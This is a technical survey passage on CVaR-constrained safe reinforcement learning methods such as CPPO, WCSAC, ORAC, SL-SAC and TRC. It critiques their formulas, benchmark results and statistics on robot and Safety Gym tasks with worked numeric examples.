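CPPO has the highest average on all five tasks, but only its lead on Swimmer is clearly larger than chance would explain. If the standard deviations are over the ten policies, that lead is about four standard errors, and the other four leads are between 0.7 and 1.5 standard errors. Leading on all five tasks is also mild evidence that CPPO is better, since one of two equally good algorithms would do so about once in 16 times.

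A constraint cannot raise the best achievable average return, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge. If CPPO does beat PPO on average return, the penalty must be helping the search for a good policy. They suggest that penalising poor episodes also benefits the average. This is plausible on tasks where a robot can fall, since avoiding falls improves the average return as well as the worst returns. The extra unclipped gradient may also let the policy change faster than it does under PPO. A run that clipped the penalty too would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

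The 2014 algorithm's failure is weak evidence about CVaR constraints, because the plain policy gradient has no constraint and scores about the same on every task. Both lack PPO's improvements, which is enough to explain their returns of 7.4 and 12.8 on Ant.

Ying and colleagues tested the effect of disturbances by changing the mass of four of the robots after training. The standard mass was 3.53 for Hopper and 34.6 for Swimmer, for example. Returns fell whether the robot became heavier or lighter. CPPO kept the highest returns overall, with the clearest advantage on Swimmer and Hopper. Its advantage was also clearest on these two tasks when the robots' observations contained random noise. When the noise was chosen to do the most damage, CPPO also did clearly better on HalfCheetah.

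Swimmer and Hopper are also among the tasks where CPPO had a large lead without any disturbance. A policy that starts higher and loses the same amount still ends higher, so part of the apparent robustness may come from the original lead. The fraction of its own return that each policy loses would be a better measure of robustness.

The experiments do not test the constraint itself, because Ying and colleagues report neither the CVaR of the returns nor how often a policy met its floor. CVaR describes how returns vary across one policy's episodes, so the standard deviations in the table, which are taken across trained policies, cannot replace it. The experiments also include no method with a mean-cost constraint, which could only have constrained the objective because the tasks have no separate cost.

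CPPO has done less well as a baseline in other researchers' experiments. In *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023), agents trained with CPPO to drive a simulated Jackal, a small wheeled robot, stayed at their starting positions. The paper attributes CPPO's weak results to the high variance of CVaR estimates from sampled episodes and to the Lagrangian method. Agents trained with another method, which learns the distribution of costs, stayed there too, so sampling variance cannot be the whole explanation.

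### A clipped penalty for a four-legged robot

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, started from CPPO and changed the penalty. They trained policies for the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, in simulation on flat ground, then tested them in conditions not included in training. Like Ying and colleagues, they constrain the return rather than a separate cost. Their α is the size of the tail, and the policies below are labeled by that size, so the 5% policy has a confidence level of 0.95.

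They give three reasons for their changes. Gradients from whole episodes are noisy, so they use PPO's advantage estimates instead. Dividing by a small tail size can turn one very bad return into a very large policy step, so they clip the penalty as well as the reward. Finally, waiting for every episode to finish wastes time when 2,048 simulated robots run in parallel, so they cut episodes off after T steps and use the critic's prediction for the rest.

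The printed clip works in the wrong direction. For an episode with shortfall x, the loss contains

λ/(1 − α) × min( ρx, (1 + δ)x ),

and the agent minimises it. With x = 10 and δ = 0.2, an action that has become more likely, at ρ = 1.5, contributes min(15, 12) = 12. The term is flat there, so the correction disappears just when the policy has moved towards a bad episode. At ρ = 0.5 the term still has a slope and keeps pushing the probability down. PPO's minimum belongs in a quantity to maximise. For a penalty, the equivalent is max(ρx, (1 − δ)x), which is flat at ρ = 0.5 and has a slope at ρ = 1.5. Even the corrected clip limits only ρ and not x, so a terrible return still has its full effect on the first step of each batch.

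Cutting episodes off after T steps and using the critic to estimate the remaining return changes what the constraint measures. Suppose a robot earns 10 in the first T steps, then either falls and earns nothing more or earns another 20, with equal probability. The true returns are 10 and 30, so the worst half average 10. The critic predicts the mean remaining return, which is 10, so every shortened episode has an estimated return of 20. These estimates hide the risk of falling, though a later stretch of T steps that includes the fall would reflect it. The constraint therefore applies to stretches of walking rather than whole episodes.

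The floor β moves here too, because Zeng and Dixit set it to 0.3 times the current VaR of the returns plus 0.7 times its previous value. VaR is the upper edge of the worst returns and CVaR is their average, so a policy that has stopped changing has a CVaR below the floor unless its worst returns are all equal. They do this deliberately to keep the constraint active. They also cap λ at λmax, so late in training λ should sit at its cap, similar to the spurious fixed points that Chow and colleagues avoid by doubling λmax. The algorithm then maximises the average return plus λmax times the average of the worst returns, so the trade-off depends on λmax.

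Over ten training runs with a 25% tail, the new algorithm learned more slowly than PPO at first but reached a similar return by the end. CPPO was unstable and converged more slowly. CPPO lacked both the clip and the shortened episodes, so the comparison cannot show which of the two helped.

### Tests under disturbance

Zeng and Dixit trained PPO and policies with CVaR tails of 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%, using ten seeds for each. They ran every policy in 1,000 parallel simulations of eight disturbed environments.

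| Best policy | Environments |
|---|---|
| Smaller tails | drifting noise in the velocity readings; joint commands delayed by 0.05 seconds; rough ground with height differences of up to 10 cm; random pushes every 5 seconds |
| 25% tail | altered friction; outdated sensor readings |
| PPO | altered joint gains; a 20-degree incline |

The 5% policy had nearly twice PPO's average return and nearly twice its CVaR in two of the eight unseen environments, one with drifting noise and one with delayed commands, though the abstract describes this as the result for unseen environments in general. PPO did best in two others, which Zeng and Dixit note are the closest to the training conditions.

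This is better evidence for the tail constraint than Ying and colleagues provide, because it includes the CVaR of the returns and changes only the tail size in the algorithm. More emphasis on the worst training episodes helped against several disturbances that never occurred in training. The best tail size depended on the disturbance, which the designer does not know in advance.

Zeng and Dixit compared two of the constrained policies with PPO on the real robot, using flat ground, a ramp, and turf that hid soft cones 11 cm high. A trial on the turf succeeded if the robot stayed on its feet for 80 seconds while following commands. Each cell gives the success rate and the reward per second.

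| Terrain | 5% policy | 25% policy | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100%, 1.05 | 100%, 1.31 | 100%, 1.35 |
| Ramp | 55%, 0.95 | 70%, 1.32 | 30%, 1.18 |
| Turf with hidden cones | 85%, 1.01 | 60%, 1.14 | 55%, 1.09 |

The stated number of trials is 15 per cell, but rates such as 70% and 30% are impossible with 15 trials, while all the reported rates are possible with 20. With 20 trials, the 25% policy leads PPO on the ramp by 14 successes to 6, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The 5% policy's lead on the turf, 17 to 11, is less certain.

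The 5% policy also shows how a strict tail constraint can fail. It took short steps on the ramp and could not climb it in about 30% of trials. At a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, it stopped advancing both on the ramp and when a cone trapped one of its feet. A robot that barely moves seldom falls, so some of the policy's 85% on the turf may come from moving little more than from walking well.

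### Choosing a policy during operation

Because no tail size was best everywhere, Zeng and Dixit let the robot choose among the three policies while it walked. They treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. The robot runs one policy for a short episode, records the reward, and picks the policy with the highest upper confidence bound. The bound is the policy's average reward so far plus a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for policies with few trials or variable rewards.

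Over seven trials per terrain, the robot settled on PPO on flat ground and on the 25% policy on the ramp within 5,000 control steps, about two minutes. On the turf, it stopped choosing the 5% policy and chose the other two almost equally often.

On the turf, the bandit rejected the 5% policy, which fell least often, because the bandit maximises average reward and that policy had the lowest. Zeng and Dixit list this among the limitations, along with the assumption that average rewards stay stable over time. Another weakness is that each episode lasts only ten control steps, or a fifth of a second at 50 steps per second. A stumble that begins under one policy can easily end under the next and be attributed to it.

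### PPO variants with a separate cost

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2023) use a cost separate from the reward in *Task-Oriented Cross-System Design for Timely and Accurate Modeling in the Metaverse*. A person moves a real robotic arm, and a simulated copy has to follow it over a network. Each millisecond, the agent decides which joint angles to transmit and how far ahead to predict the movement. The reward is the reduction in network traffic, and the cost is the error in the copy's position and orientation.

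Their algorithm, C-PPO, follows the alternating scheme of CRPO and has no multiplier λ. If the estimated CVaR is within the limit, C-PPO takes a step on PPO's clipped objective for the reward; otherwise, it takes a step to reduce the cost. It therefore needs no learning rate for λ and avoids the oscillation that λ can cause. The printed cost objective uses a minimum where it should use a maximum, as does the quadruped study's penalty. One line of the pseudocode also maximises the cost objective, while the text minimises it.

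C-PPO uses CVaR only to choose which kind of step to take. The cost step lowers the average cost without giving bad outcomes extra weight, which does not always improve the tail. Meng and colleagues also compute the CVaR over the critic's predictions of the expected remaining cost, across the states and actions that the agent visits, rather than over the episode cost. Suppose the remaining cost from every state is 1,000 with a probability of 1% and otherwise 0. An accurate critic predicts 10 everywhere, so the CVaR of its predictions is 10, while the CVaR of the actual cost at α = 0.95 is 200.

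In tests by Meng and colleagues, the agent cut its traffic by 83% during training, to 8 packets per second. The long-term cost stayed below the limit of 25 with a probability of 98.5%, above the 95% confidence level. They also tested a version that constrained the average error instead of CVaR. Its average error was 0.041, compared with 0.032 for C-PPO. C-PPO's lower error is expected, because a CVaR limit is stricter than a limit of the same size on the mean. They do not report the CVaR for the mean-constrained version, so the results don't show whether the tail constraint achieved anything that a tighter mean constraint could not.

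The more recent *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) controls the mean cost with a PID-type multiplier instead of estimating the tail, and it penalizes actions on which five separately trained cost critics disagree. Disagreement indicates that the critics have seen too little relevant data. It does not measure how much the cost varies from episode to episode, and Hou and colleagues state that disagreement is neither a tail probability nor a safety guarantee.

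The penalty comes from a formula for pricing financial options, but for fixed settings it equals a constant times the standard deviation of the critics' predictions. At the default settings the constant is about 0.0145, and a further weight of 0.15 reduces it to 0.0022. The algorithm adds this penalty to the cost advantage before rescaling the sum. Unless the critics' disagreement is hundreds of times larger than typical cost advantages, the penalty hardly changes the update, and the algorithm is close to PPO with a mean-cost constraint.

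Hou and colleagues compared seven algorithms, including their own version of CPPO, on Hopper, Ant and three navigation tasks. They ran each algorithm with five seeds per task and a million training steps. The cost was a small penalty for large actions plus an occasional spike, so that a policy could meet a limit on mean cost and still have high tail costs. They report that no other algorithm had both a higher average return and a lower CVaR than BCPPO on any task. This claim is modest, because an algorithm with the highest return and the worst CVaR would also satisfy it. On one navigation task, Push1, BCPPO was at least as good as every other algorithm on both measures.

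## Soft actor-critic methods that learn the distribution of cost

PPO discards its episodes after each update, so an update can use only the few bad ones in the latest batch. Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores every step in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (*WCSAC*; Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives SAC a critic that learns the distribution of future cost as well as its mean. The algorithm calculates CVaR from the critic's prediction and does not have to wait for rare bad episodes. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) proposes a more general model that accepts several definitions of safety.

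### The navigation tasks

Researchers usually test these methods on Safety Gym's navigation tasks. OpenAI announced the suite in *Safety Gym* (2019) as a way to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train.

A simulated robot moves around a flat arena and senses the distance to nearby objects. It must reach a marked area in the Goal tasks and press the correct button in the Button tasks. It earns reward for getting closer to its target and a bonus for reaching it. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, including steps where the robot presses the wrong button, and the usual cost budget is 25. Task names combine the robot, the task and the difficulty, so PointGoal1 is the first level of the Goal task for the Point robot.

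Ray and colleagues randomised the layout at the start of every episode to stop agents from memorising a route. An unlucky layout can therefore produce a high cost even under a generally safe policy, so these tasks are a natural test for tail constraints.

### A Gaussian model of future cost

For each state x and action a, WCSAC's critic predicts the mean m and the standard deviation σ of the discounted cost still to come, and treats that cost as Gaussian. The mean follows the usual Bellman equation. If the state and action fix the cost of the current step, the equation for the variance simplifies to

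σ²(x, a) = γ² × ( average of σ² at the next step + variance of m at the next step ).

The first term is the uncertainty that will remain after the next step, and the second is the uncertainty about where that step leads. Suppose a step with zero cost leads with equal probability to a state where the future cost is known to be 10 or one where it is known to be 30. Without discounting, the future cost before the step has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10.

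Both equations link one step to the next, so the critic can learn from any stored step. The buffer must still contain some visits to high-cost states, because the critic cannot learn about accidents that are missing from its data.

For a Gaussian,

CVaR = m + σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / (1 − α),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹(α) is its α-quantile. At α = 0.9 the quantile is 1.28, the density there is 0.1755, and the factor on σ is 1.755. A policy with a mean cost of 20 and a standard deviation of 10 has a CVaR of 37.5. It passes a mean budget of 25 but fails a CVaR budget of the same size. To pass, it would have to lower its mean to about 7.5 or its standard deviation to about 2.8.

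The formula can be wrong in either direction when costs are not Gaussian. In the example with future costs of 10 and 30, the true CVaR at α = 0.9 is 30, so the formula overstates it. The policy that illustrated Cantelli's inequality has the same mean and standard deviation, but its true CVaR is 50, so the formula understates it. Trust-region methods later used the same formula.

### Updating the policy and the multiplier

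WCSAC trains its policy to minimise

τ log π(a | x) − Q(x, a) + λ CVaR(x, a),

averaged over states from the replay buffer and actions from the current policy. Q is the reward critic's prediction, and τ is the weight on SAC's bonus for varied actions. SAC-Lagrangian minimises the same expression with the mean future cost in place of CVaR, which is the special case α = 0. WCSAC needs no VaR variable ν, because the critic supplies the tail directly.

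The multiplier λ rises when the average predicted CVaR over the stored states is above the budget, and falls when it is below. In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (2022), Yang, Simão and colleagues usually give λ a higher learning rate than the other variables, because a slow multiplier did not make the policy safe fast enough. Chow and colleagues' theorem instead requires λ to be on the slowest timescale. Yang and colleagues state that they have no convergence proof.

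Errors in the critic's cost estimates also affect the multiplier. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) identifies these errors as a cause of unstable multipliers in earlier methods that reuse stored experience.

### Results with the Gaussian critic

The 2021 experiments included StaticEnv, a simple task with the goal and hazards in fixed positions and a budget of 15. Yang and colleagues trained each method three times and ran each trained policy for 100 episodes. The table converts their risk levels, which give the size of the tail, into confidence levels.

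| Method | Mean cost | Average cost of worst 10% | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met its mean budget, but the worst 10% of its episodes accounted for 99% of its total cost, and its tail was worse than that of unconstrained SAC. Only WCSAC at α = 0.9 kept the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes at or below 15, and it had the lowest return in the table. Each method had three training runs, so SAC-Lagrangian's worst 30 episodes could all come from one bad run, and the size of its tail is uncertain.

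### Replacing the Gaussian with quantiles

The 2022 version of WCSAC offers an implicit quantile network as an alternative critic. The network takes a probability level as an additional input and predicts the corresponding quantile of future cost, so the cost distribution can have any shape the network can represent. To estimate CVaR at α = 0.9, the algorithm draws random levels between 0.9 and 1 and averages the predicted quantiles.

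Yang and colleagues designed a small game to show the difference between the Gaussian and quantile critics. A spy carries out up to 100 missions and chooses how much risk to take on each one. Riskier missions yield more information on average but leave more traces, which count as the cost. In one version, every spy completes all 100 missions, so the total cost is roughly Gaussian, and the policies trained with either critic kept CVaR at α = 0.9 within the budget. In the other version, spies who gather too little information retire after five missions, so the costs form two clusters. The Gaussian critic underestimated the tail in this version and its policy exceeded the budget, while the quantile critic's policy stayed within it.

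They also trained agents on PointGoal1 and CarButton1 with a budget of 25, α = 0.5 and ten seeds. Each cell gives the return, the mean cost and the average cost of the worst half of episodes.

| Method | PointGoal1 | CarButton1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 23.1, 40.4, 61.2 | 11.5, 65.0, 80.9 |
| Gaussian critic, CVaR constraint | 19.5, 37.2, 38.3 | 7.1, 58.5, 63.0 |
| Quantile critic, mean constraint | 15.5, 23.4, 28.7 | 1.4, 24.0, 32.3 |
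| Quantile critic, CVaR constraint | 9.2, 20.8, 22.6 | 0.6, 16.0, 20.1 |

Only the quantile critic with the CVaR constraint kept the tail of the cost distribution within 25 on both tasks. Its returns were much lower than those of unconstrained SAC, which were 28.9 and 21.4. On CarButton1, the constrained robot hardly performed the task.

Much of the improvement came from the new critic rather than the tail constraint. With only a mean constraint, replacing SAC-Lagrangian's critic with the quantile critic cut the mean cost on PointGoal1 from 40.4 to 23.4. SAC-Lagrangian and the Gaussian version both ended with a small λ while their policies were still over budget, which suggests that their critics underestimated cost.

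The reported spread of costs is suspiciously narrow. For the Gaussian version on PointGoal1, a mean of 37.2 and a worst-half average of 38.3 imply that the better half averaged 36.2, even though every episode had a new layout. One possible explanation is that the evaluation averaged several episodes before selecting the worst half, which would understate every tail cost in the table.

### Future cost from a state is not episode cost

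Under WCSAC's definition, a policy is safe if the CVaR of its future cost is within the budget at every state and action it visits. Chow and colleagues constrain the CVaR of the whole episode's cost, and neither condition implies the other.

Suppose 1% of episodes reach a state from which a cost of 100 is certain, and the other episodes cost nothing. The episode CVaR at α = 0.9 is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but the policy fails the per-state condition once it reaches the bad state. The reverse can also happen. Suppose each episode lasts one step and starts in one of two equally likely states. The first state always leads to a cost of 25, and the second leads to a cost of 250 with probability 1% and no cost otherwise. Future cost has a CVaR of 25 from either state, which meets the per-state condition, but the CVaR over all episodes is 36.25, which exceeds the budget.

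WCSAC does not strictly enforce either condition, because λ responds to an average over stored states. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the original constraint concerns starting states. They argue that using stored states instead is valid if discounting is strong or episodes are very long, since any state can then count as a starting state. They convert the budget to discounted units by assuming costs are spread evenly. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes 2.5.

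This conversion is reasonable for a mean-cost constraint, but with a tail constraint, averaging over states can remove the tail altogether. Suppose one layout in ten costs 200, spread evenly over the episode, and the others cost nothing. The mean is 20 and the episode CVaR at α = 0.9 is 200. If the robot's observations reveal which kind of layout it is in, its future cost is certain, and a perfect critic predicts a discounted CVaR of about 20 in the costly layouts and 0 in the others. The average is 2, below the converted budget of 2.5, so λ falls exactly as it would under a mean-cost constraint, while the episode CVaR stays at eight times the episode budget.

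The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula avoids this problem if all states share one value of ν. In the example, minimizing the averaged expression over ν gives 20, which is the CVaR over all layouts combined, so λ would rise. The critic in effect uses a separate ν for each state, so it does not account for the differences between layouts.

This may explain a result in McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They compared the quantile version of WCSAC with a version that uses the shared formula, following Kim, Cho and colleagues' method for spectral risk measures. With a budget of 10 and α = 0.5, the original had an episode CVaR of 14.3 on PointGoal1 and 25.8 on PointButton1, compared with 9.0 and 13.0 for the version with the shared formula. McCarthy and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of optimising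 a nonlinear risk measure.

### Exploring optimistically

A tail constraint can also keep an agent from discovering good safe behaviour. If the critic overestimates the cost of an unfamiliar route, the agent avoids the route and never collects the data that would correct the estimate.

McCarthy and colleagues address this with Optimistic Risk-Averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), which uses a separate policy to collect data. ORAC trains several critics from different random starting weights and uses their disagreement to measure what the agent does not yet know. It adds a multiple of the disagreement to the predicted reward and subtracts a multiple from the predicted cost quantiles. At each step it shifts the average action in the direction that most improves this optimistic trade-off, within a set distance of the ordinary policy. The weight on cost also drops when the optimistic CVaR is below the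 budget. ORAC uses this optimism only to collect data and trains the ordinary policy without it.

Their first test is a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a hidden guard is present, and the long route always has a cost of 4. The CVaR at α = 0.95 must not exceed 5. A guard is present in 15% of episodes, so the short route has a mean cost of 4.7 and a CVaR of 20. It would satisfy the same limit on mean cost, but it violates the CVaR constraint.

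SAC-Lagrangian took the short route in every training run. WCSAC found the long route in six runs out of ten, and ORAC in all ten. With a guard in only 10% of episodes, WCSAC found the long route in three runs and ORAC in eight. Over both settings, ORAC succeeded in 18 runs out of 20 and WCSAC in 9, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The maze needed a small bonus in one corner to encourage agents to explore the long route.

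The gains were smaller on navigation tasks. McCarthy and colleagues used episodes of 400 steps, a budget of 10, and the shared CVaR formula for WCSAC. Each cell shows the return and the episode CVaR at α = 0.5.

| Method, trained at α = 0.5 | PointGoal1 | PointButton1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian (mean constraint) | 35.1, 25.4 | 14.6, 29.4 |
| WCSAC | 33.8, 8.7 | 14.2, 11.9 |
| ORAC | 34.2, 8.9 | 13.9, 9.6 |

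On PointGoal1, WCSAC's tail cost was two-thirds lower than SAC-Lagrangian's, and its return was only 4% lower. SAC-Lagrangian also exceeded its own budget, with a mean cost of 15.5, so part of the difference comes from a poorly enforced mean constraint. ORAC's advantage over WCSAC was within the variation between seeds on both tasks. At α = 0.75, both methods slightly exceeded the budget on PointButton1.

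The last test was to keep a building comfortable during random power cuts. The agent cannot prevent a power cut, but it can charge a battery in advance. With a budget of 720 at α = 0.95, both tail-constrained methods had a CVaR of about 700, compared with 861 for SAC-Lagrangian, but their penalty for drawing power from the grid was more than twice SAC-Lagrangian's. ORAC's penalty was about 8% smaller than WCSAC's.

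### Updating the multiplier from real episodes

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) keeps WCSAC's quantile critic for updating the policy but not for updating the multiplier λ. Its algorithm, SL-SAC, takes each recent training episode's total cost, computes the CVaR of these totals and raises λ if the CVaR exceeds the budget. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, λ still responds to the observed costs.

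In the example with one costly layout in ten, some of the recent episodes would have a cost of 200, so λ would rise. SL-SAC thus uses the same whole-episode quantity that Chow and colleagues constrain, and it has the same shortage of tail episodes. The policy's penalty still depends on the critic's CVaR from each state, and the recent episodes come from slightly older policies that were still exploring.

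SL-SAC also trains three pairs of reward critics and adds random noise to each of their updates, a technique called Langevin dynamics. The noise helps the critics escape poor solutions and keeps them from becoming identical. Keswani and colleagues found that the same noise made the cost critic unstable, so they train it conventionally.

They prove that if the critic's quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, its CVaR is wrong by at most δ/√(1 − α). For δ = 2, this bound is 2.8 at α = 0.5 and 8.9 at α = 0.95. A designer could subtract the bound from the budget as a safety margin, but δ is unknown in practice and the experiments don't include this margin.

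On ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25 and α = 0.5, SL-SAC had the lowest mean cost on seven, including one tie. It did best on the six velocity tasks, in which a simulated body must move without exceeding a speed limit. In the Ant task it had a return of 3,104 and a mean cost of 3.6, compared with 2,846 and 10.6 for WCSAC and 1,707 and 13.7 for SAC-Lagrangian. The navigation results were weaker. On PointGoal1, SL-SAC had a return of 11.0 and a mean cost of 16.9, while SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 15.0 and a mean cost of 20.0, also below 25.

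The results table reports mean costs, not the CVaR that SL-SAC constrains. Because costs are never negative, CVaR at α = 0.5 is at most twice the mean, so a mean below 12.5 guarantees a CVaR below the budget of 25. Seven of SL-SAC's ten results have means below 12.5. The other three, Hopper, PointCircle1 and PointGoal1, could have a CVaR above or below the budget.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured tail cost directly, as the average cost of the worst 10 of 100 episodes run after training. One of their designs, which resembles SL-SAC, trains the policy with a quantile critic and adjusts the multiplier using the CVaR of recent episode costs. On PointGoal1 with a budget of 25, stronger penalties drove its return towards zero, but the tail cost stayed above about 130. A robot that no longer pursues the goal can still spend much of an episode inside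 a hazard zone. On PointButton1, the tail cost stayed between 200 and 420.

These failures do not contradict McCarthy and colleagues' success on PointGoal1, because they used shorter episodes and measured the worst half or quarter of episodes, a milder standard than the worst tenth.

On the HalfCheetah and Hopper velocity tasks, a controller that Tetteh and Fleming adapted from ORAC brought the tail of the cost distribution within budget and kept a high return. They suggest that controlling the tail works where a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A running robot can stay just below the speed limit and lose little reward. In the navigation tasks, safe episodes either earned little reward or were too rare to bring down the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes.

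## Trust-region methods with a CVaR constraint

A Lagrange multiplier increases only after the policy has violated the constraint, and it may need many updates to reach the right value. Trust-region methods such as CPO instead include the constraint in each update and limit how far the update can move the policy. CVaR is harder to constrain this way than the mean cost, because the algorithm has to predict the tail of the cost distribution for a policy it has never run.

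*TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2023) bases this prediction on the mean of the episode cost and the mean of its square. Most later work in this line keeps that approach or fixes part of it.

### Predicting the tail of a new policy

Let m be the current policy's mean episode cost. Like CPO, TRC predicts the new policy's mean as

m′ = m + E[ρ A_C] / (1 − γ),

where A_C is an action's cost advantage and ρ, as in PPO, is the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The average runs over the old policy's data, with step t weighted by γᵗ. Such a prediction from old data is called a surrogate.

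TRC adds a surrogate for q, the mean of the squared episode cost. If a step costs c and the discounted cost after it is G, the total from that step onwards is c + γG, and its square is

c² + 2γcG + γ²G².

A critic can therefore learn the expected square from one step to the next, much as it learns the expected cost. With A_S as the advantage for the squared cost, the surrogate is

q′ = q + E₂[ρ A_S] / (1 − γ²),

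where E₂ weights step t by γ²ᵗ. TRC then treats the episode cost as Gaussian, as WCSAC does, and predicts a CVaR of

m′ + k √(q′ − m′²).

The factor k depends only on the confidence level α. Kim and Oh use α = 0.875, so the tail is the worst eighth of episodes and k is 1.647.

The update maximises the predicted return while keeping the predicted CVaR within β. It also limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities to δ. To make the problem solvable, TRC replaces the return and the CVaR with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one.

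### One update in numbers

Suppose the current policy has m = 10 and q = 164. Its variance is 164 − 100 = 64, so its standard deviation is 8. The formula gives a CVaR of 23.2, which is below a budget of 25.

The policy has two parameters. A step (x₁, x₂) changes the predicted return by 3x₁ + 4x₂. Only x₂ affects cost, raising m by 5 and q by 240 per unit. The slope of the predicted CVaR in x₂ is then

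5 + 1.647 × (240 − 2 × 10 × 5) / (2 × 8) = 19.4.

Let the trust region be a circle of radius 0.2. Without the constraint, the best step is (0.12, 0.16), which increases the return by 1.0 but raises CVaR to 26.3. Only 1.8 of the CVaR budget is unused, so x₂ can be at most 0.094. The best permitted step is (0.177, 0.094), which increases the return by 0.91, or 9% less. The constraint has turned the step towards x₁, which does not affect the predicted CVaR. The same limit on the mean cost would not have changed the step, because the predicted mean is at most 11 anywhere in the circle.

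This solution also has a multiplier, about 0.12 units of return per unit of CVaR. TRC recomputes it at every update, so it cannot lag behind the policy.

If CVaR started at 30 with the same slopes, a step in the circle could reduce it by at most 3.9, which would not be enough to meet the budget. TRC would then take the step that lowers the predicted CVaR most, here to 26.1, regardless of the return. CPO recovers from an infeasible policy in the same way.

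### What the theorem covers

Kim and Oh prove that the new policy's CVaR is at most the surrogate plus a penalty that grows with the largest distance, across all states, between the old and new action probabilities. The proof assumes finitely many states, and the bound applies to CVaR as computed by the Gaussian formula.

TRC omits the penalty because it would force very small steps, and it limits the average divergence instead of the largest. It therefore enforces the constraint on a prediction rather than on an upper bound. The omitted penalty can be large. For example, if γ is 0.99, the largest expected future cost is 2.5, the average step cost is 0.025 and the divergence is 0.001 in every state, the bound allows an error of about 28 in q. For comparison, the square of the discounted budget in Kim and Oh's experiments would be only 6.25.

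The Gaussian assumption is easier to fix. Tangri and Calliess point out that the Cantelli condition is also the worst-case CVaR limit for a given mean and variance. At α = 0.875, using it replaces the factor 1.647 with 2.646. The CVaR bound for the example policy would then be 31.2, which exceeds the budget.

### Analysis: the surrogate forgets earlier costs

Our independent analysis shows that the surrogate for q can also have the wrong slope, however small the step is, because its penalty contains a term that shrinks only in proportion to the distance between the policies. CPO's surrogate for the mean has the right slope for small steps because its error shrinks with the square of that distance.

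Suppose the first step of an episode always costs 10. At the second and last step, the agent takes a risky action with probability p = 0.1. The risky action costs another 10, and the alternative costs nothing. Costs are undiscounted. The risky action raises the squared episode cost from 100 to 400, so q rises by 300 per unit of p. But A_S includes only costs from the second step onwards, where the square rises from 0 to 100, so the surrogate's slope is 100.

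The variance increases with p at a rate of 80, but TRC's surrogate predicts that it decreases at a rate of 120. By the Gaussian formula, CVaR should rise by 32 per unit of p, but the surrogate predicts a fall of 23. An update based on the surrogate would treat the risky action as a way to reduce risk.

The missing piece is the product of earlier and later costs, which Canary can include because its state contains the accumulated cost.

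This matters less when the episode cost varies more relative to its mean. Suppose a long task has γ = 0.99 and about the same expected future cost in every state, and the new policy raises the cost of every step equally. The surrogate then has the wrong sign if the standard deviation of the episode cost is below about 0.8 times the mean. In Kim and Oh's Point task the ratio was nearly 3, and the surrogate's increase would then be about 70% of the true increase. That may be why TRC worked in their experiments.

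### TRC in simulation and on a real robot

Kim and Oh trained each method with five seeds on Safety Gym's Goal task, using three robots. The cost budget was 25 per 1,000 steps. The training cost was a smooth function of the distance to the nearest hazard, while the violations in the results are steps inside hazards. Each table cell gives the score, the mean number of violations per 1,000 steps, and the CVaR computed with the Gaussian formula.

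| Method | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | 12.9, 3, 17 | 15.6, 2, 16 | 11.1, 4, 19 |
| CPO | 8.3, 20, 58 | 12.9, 11, 41 | 6.0, 21, 56 |
| WCSAC | −0.2, 16, 167 | 5.6, 3, 67 | 10.5, 1, 9 |
| Chow and colleagues' policy gradient | 0.0, 26, 158 | −0.4, 24, 135 | not reported |
| CPPO | −1.7, 19, 124 | −1.2, 6, 52 | not reported |

The score is the return divided by one plus the number of violations, so a single violation halves it. The score alone doesn't show how much return TRC gave up to avoid violations. CPO had no CVaR limit, but Kim and Oh ran it with three limits on mean cost and reported the best result.

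Some of the CVaR figures are impossible. Violations cannot be negative, so the worst eighth of episodes can average at most eight times the overall mean. For WCSAC on Car, that limit is about 24, or 28 allowing for rounding, but the table lists 67. WCSAC may well have met the budget there. The same check supports the claim that TRC met the budget on Car, where the limit is about 20, but it doesn't settle the question for Doggo, where the limit is above 30.

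In the real-robot test, a Jackal had to reach a goal among obstacles without further training. TRC had no collisions in ten episodes and an average return of 12.5. CPO collided in four episodes and averaged 3.2. WCSAC never collided but averaged −0.6, so it made no useful progress. Ten episodes are again weak evidence about rare collisions. The headline 1.93-fold performance improvement for TRC is an average of four ratios, and the Jackal's ratio of 3.9 accounts for most of the gain.

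### Reusing old data and recovering from several violations

TRC discards its data after each update. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* introduced its successor, off-policy TRC, which learns from a replay buffer. The surrogates reweight each stored action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected it. These ratios become very noisy when the two policies differ, so off-policy TRC adapts the size of the trust region to keep the policy near the stored data.

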